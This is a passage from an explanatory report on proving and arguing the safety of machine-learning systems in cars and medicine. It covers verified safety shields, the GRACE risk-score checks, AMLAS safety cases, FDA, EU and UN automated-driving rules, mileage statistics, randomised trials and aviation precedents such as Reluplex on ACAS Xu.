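The verified layer prevented every collision, but it also stopped for harmless obstacles beside the lane. Letting it use the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries removed most of these stops. Designers normally forbid a verified layer from relying on a learned component. The original guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection, and Bansal and colleagues prove that this exception preserves it, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output.

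If both fail, the risk can be higher than with the original layer. This could well happen, because both use the same sensors and glare or fog could affect them together. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

### Confident and doubtful heart patients

Martins, Barbosa and colleagues used verification at run time to decide when doctors should question a risk score called GRACE (*Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems*). GRACE adds up points for eight factors to predict death or a heart attack. For each new patient, a model checker varied age by up to 4 years, heart rate by 5 beats a minute, systolic blood pressure by 3 mmHg and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, by 0.1 mg/dL. If no combination of these changes moved the patient between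 high and low risk, the system labelled the assessment confident. Each check took about 0.03 s.

They applied this to 460 patients from a Portuguese hospital. The score was right for 57.3% of the 384 confident cases and 46.1% of the 76 doubtful ones, compared with 55.2% overall. With so few doubtful patients, the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because calling everyone low-risk would have been right for 93% of patients, since only 33 died or had a heart attack within 30 days.

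The published rates imply that two of the 33 events were in the doubtful group, and the score had correctly rated both patients as high-risk. The six patients with events whom it rated as low-risk were all in the confident group, so sending the doubtful patients to a doctor would have caught none of these mistakes. The check tests only how close a patient is to the threshold. It proves that small measurement errors cannot change a confident patient's category, but it doesn't test whether that category is right.

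Martins (2020), in *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence*, also tried passing the doubtful patients to a second model. The second models that worked best were another published risk score and a trained decision tree.

A shield changes the treatment itself. In the simulated diabetes tests of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that predicted the effect of each dose intervened in a minority of decisions but raised the running time from 2–11 s to 84–434 s. An insulin pump, which adjusts its dose every few minutes, could probably tolerate such delays better than a car. A shield with simple fixed rules was much faster.

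### Whether the small layer is enough

This design is useful because only the small layer has to be readable and proved. The safety theorem does not depend on how the network works, so a carmaker could use a network with billions of parameters and retrain it every night without repeating the proof. Interpretable models also suit this layer. The braking tree, for example, could work well there, even though it can only brake and would drive poorly on its own.

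This argument is convincing when people can specify the hazard and a simple action can prevent it. The most visible drawback is needless intervention. If the layer intervenes so often that a car finishes only one route in ten, the car is useless, and its owner would soon want to switch the layer off. Making the layer less cautious requires more information, and each new input is another possible source of failure.

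The layer also depends on its own inputs and environment model. If the model assumes a dry road but the road is wet, the layer lets a car hold its speed of 20 m/s until the gap falls below 63.3 m, although the car needs 70 m to stop. If the layer and the network read the same faulty glucose sensor, both act on the wrong value. A separate sensor would help, unless the same conditions disable both sensors.

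Anisimov and colleagues add that a shield can hide the fact that a policy no longer behaves safely on its own. The car keeps avoiding collisions, but only because the shield intervenes increasingly often. Engineers should therefore count the interventions. If the shield brakes once every 1,000 km in spring and once every 50 km in autumn, either the policy or the traffic has probably changed.

The design is hardest to apply to treatments such as those for sepsis, because a layer that blocks an extreme dose must substitute another, and for many patients nobody knows which dose would be safe.

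## What regulators and safety engineers accept as evidence

A carmaker or hospital with a proof about a model still has to convince other people that the whole system is safe enough to use. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The proof can be one item of that evidence.

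### Where a proof fits in a safety case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers write a safety case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component is responsible for.
2. Turn those into precise requirements for the model.
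3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify that the model meets its requirements.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the result.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

The second stage can change a requirement considerably. In one example, a car must locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 m from a crossing. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could contain the pedestrian.

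In the fifth stage of AMLAS, developers can use testing, formal verification or both, so a safety case can satisfy AMLAS without a proof. Developers who do use a proof must also justify the claims that the formula captures the requirement and that the verifier's mathematical model matches the learned model and its surroundings. The guidance includes the second claim in its template but does not develop the argument for it. Developers must work out that argument themselves, and it is the hardest part because it covers the patient, the traffic and the inputs.

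Hawkins and colleagues also want results stated in terms a safety engineer can use. For example, proving that an image classifier tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 reveals little about how well it works in rain.

Under AMLAS, developers should always set requirements for performance and robustness, and they can add others, such as interpretability. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) recommends considering interpretability case by case. It also warns that a model can perform well without being safe, because a test set may contain too few patients with rare conditions. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease, a model that misses every such patient can still be 99.9% accurate.

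### A short safety case for the braking tree

Suppose a carmaker claims that its car fails to stop for a stationary obstacle on at most 3 approaches in 100,000, provided the obstacle comes into view while there is still room to stop. The decision tree triggers braking at 27, 67 and 123 m, which allows for half a second between decisions and a sensor error of up to 3 m. The carmaker's claim depends on several smaller ones.

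| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the gap reading is within 3 m and the brakes perform as assumed, the car stops in time | Proof |
| The program in the car makes the same decisions as the tree | Proof, or tests on both sides of every threshold |
| The reading stays within 3 m on all but 1 approach in 100,000 | Sensor tests |
| The brakes take effect within a second and slow the car by at least 6 m/s² on all but 2 approaches in 100,000 | Track tests and maintenance records |
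| Other drivers can cope with how early the car brakes | Road trials and expert judgement |
| All of this stays true after release | Monitoring |

The total chance of failure is at most 1 + 2 = 3 in 100,000, whether or not sensor errors and weak brakes tend to occur together. Both numbers in the sum come from tests. The proof adds nothing to the total, because the car always stops when the proof's conditions hold.

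Showing with 95% confidence that the sensor fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure, and the brakes need about 150,000 stops. Testing the complete car would take only about 100,000 approaches without a collision. Splitting the claim into one about the sensor and one about the brakes also lowers the confidence, because two statements that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence.

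So the proof makes the trials easier to carry out and reuse, but does not reduce their number. Engineers can test the sensor without driving towards anything at 30 m/s. If they retrain the tree, they repeat a few calculations and keep the sensor and brake results, whereas with direct testing they would have to repeat all the tests.

A proof contributes less to a safety case for a model that recommends sepsis treatment. It can show that the model never recommends the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. Intensive care specialists have to judge whether that is the right rule, and only a clinical study can show whether patients do better. The safety case also needs evidence on whether doctors notice bad recommendations. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project that applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician and observed 40 doctors in a simulated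 intensive care unit to see what made them trust or question an AI system's suggestions.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, based on their intended use, technology and test performance.

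In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices should submit. It recommends tests on independent data, with separate results for groups such as women, older patients and users of different equipment. If a clinician will interpret the device's output, the manufacturer may also need to compare how clinicians perform with and without it. The FDA does not ask for an interpretable model or a formal proof, and it warns that poorly designed explanation tools could "significantly mislead users". The guidance is still a draft, but finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

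Readability matters more in deciding whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- it works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines;
- it supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
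- it lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

A scoring system that applies a published guideline to a patient's record could well meet all four conditions. But the last condition does not require an interpretable model, and the method can be machine learning. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with relevant information about the patient.

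Interpretability alone does not exempt software from being regulated as a device. The agency treats software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and tend to rely too much on automated advice under pressure. A three-branch tree that raises an emergency sepsis alarm would therefore be a device, even though a doctor could memorise it. A tree that sets insulin doses from continuous glucose readings would also be a device, because the agency counts those readings as a pattern.

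Proofs could be most useful under the rules on planned changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe in advance its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the agency has reviewed the plan as part of a marketing submission, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each of those changes. A plan for a dosing tree could allow a retrained version only if a verifier proves that it still stays within the dose limits and its accuracy remains above a set level. The guidance doesn't require such a proof, but for a small tree it would be an exact test that takes little compute.

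### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses clinical data on the device's safety and performance. It also requires manufacturers to verify and validate software, but does not require formal proof or an interpretable model.

Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023), in *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*, recommend that the amount of clinical evidence depend on the risk. They also question whether human supervision always helps. Inexperienced users may benefit most from an AI tool but are less able to supervise it, and real-time supervision can make a system less safe if the system is faster and more accurate than the person. An interpretable model does not solve that problem, because a person cannot read even a short decision tree in a tenth of a second.

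The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance, but the Act does not require formal proof. The systems must also be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. This transparency requirement is the closest EU law comes to requiring interpretability, but providers can use a neural network if they supply suitable information with it.

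These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cobalt gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where product law already provides equal protection.

The rules could change again before that date. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that in December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later. In May 2026 the industry body MedTech Europe reported that negotiators had kept both sets of duties in the AI Act amendment and left the question of an exemption to a separate revision of device law. In an earlier progress report, the Council of the EU expected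 the European Parliament to vote on that revision in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the vote is due in December 2026.

### Rules and standards for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Authorities that apply it audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. One of its requirements is almost ready for a verifier. If a slower vehicle cuts in after its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

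v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 s. A verifier could check a readable braking policy against this formula for every speed difference in a range, but the regulation relies on audits and tests and does not require a proof. UN members have also drawn up a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests and monitoring on the road.

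Countries differ in who decides whether a vehicle is safe enough. In the UK, the government authorises automated vehicles against the standard of a careful and competent human driver, set by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and regulators can seek a recall afterwards, as happened when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Neither country requires an interpretable model or a formal proof.

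Three technical standards cover how manufacturers should argue that a vehicle is safe.

- UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists hazards and topics that it must address. It leaves the choice of technology and methods to the manufacturer and sets no pass mark for safety on the road.
- ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in glare. Engineers look for situations that cause such failures and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.
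- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and requires an argument that the AI component meets its safety requirements.

All three allow interpretability and formal proof as part of the argument, but none requires either. ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification, alongside other methods, for software in its two highest risk classes.

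Requiring a proof for an entire automated car would be unrealistic, because nobody can write a formula for every image of a pedestrian. It would be much more reasonable to require one for a small braking layer, where a proof would have caught the braking tree's faulty 50 m threshold with very little effort.

### How many miles without a death

The main alternative to proof is statistical evidence. Suppose deaths occur at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then about e^(−rn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be at most 5%:

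e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n miles without the event. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives n = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

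That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence.

EU rules for fully automated vehicles set an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 mph.

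Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Drivers with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of covering it without a death.

Waymo's record includes deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That crash was not Waymo's fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. A comparison has to either count all deaths for both Waymo and human drivers, or count only deaths in crashes that the driver could have avoided.

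The evidence about ordinary crashes is much stronger. The independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, or about 64 in total. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Differences in roads, weather or reporting could explain part of this gap, but they would have to be large to explain all of it.

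Self-driving cars that have far fewer injury crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, especially since they have no drunk drivers. But the percentage reduction in deaths may differ from the reduction in injury crashes, because fatal crashes may have different causes from minor ones.

Software updates weaken the statistics further. Suppose a new release has driven 20 million miles without a death. That record alone shows only that its death rate is below about 15 per 100 million miles, a limit 14 times the human rate. Engineers can also count the miles driven on earlier releases if they can argue that the update did not make the car less safe. A proof that a braking layer still meets its specification would support part of that argument.

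### What a randomised trial can show

Medical researchers can often get statistical evidence from a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or usual care. This avoids the confounding that distorted the sepsis calculation, because doctors do not choose which patients get the new treatment.

Suppose 30% of sepsis patients die under usual care and a dosing model would lower this to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

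7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.05² ≈ 1,250 patients.

A trial of 2,500 patients is expensive but feasible, and far easier than driving 11 billion miles, because deaths are much more common per sepsis patient than per mile driven. The trial would still reveal little about rare harms. If the model gave a fatal overdose to one patient in 10,000, there would be an 88% chance that none of the 1,250 patients it treated would receive one. Seeing no cases would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 400. A proof that the model never exceeds a safe dose would cover this hazard much better, while the trial would show whether patients benefit.

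Trials also test how people use a model. In 2020, Wijnberge and colleagues tested a learned system that warns anaesthetists before a patient's blood pressure drops. Among 68 surgical patients, the median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes with the warnings and 33 minutes without them. But Maheshwari and colleagues found no significant difference that year in a trial of 214 patients, in which clinicians left about half of the alerts untreated. A proof that the alarm sounds whenever it should would have held in both hospitals, but it would not have shown whether clinicians would act on the alarm.

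### What aviation has accepted

Aviation is the closest regulated precedent, because its authorities already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, sets out how formal proof can replace some tests. Airbus had already used proofs in place of certain unit tests for A380 software.

Aviation engineers normally have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Learned models do not fit this system easily, since nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network serves. A small decision tree could fit better, because engineers could examine each branch and write down the requirement it meets.

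The best-known proofs about learned components concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. In 2017 the Reluplex verifier checked 45 experimental neural networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that approximated the system's lookup tables. One property required the networks to advise a strong right turn when an intruder was close and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved several properties, found violations of others and ran out of time on one. Each property covered a single piece of advice, so the proofs did not show that two aircraft would stay apart throughout an encounter. They also did not count towards approval, because the ACAS Xu standard published in 2020 kept the lookup tables.

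The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in working out how such proofs might count as evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper on machine learning as the agency's first usable guidance for systems that assist people. In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace then tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last.

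The project examined monotonicity and stability. Monotonicity here means that the estimated life does not increase when the sensor readings show more wear. Stability means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate. The verifier could prove such properties for limited ranges of inputs or find counterexamples. The project was research into what a future applicant might submit, and it did not lead to approval of an aircraft system.
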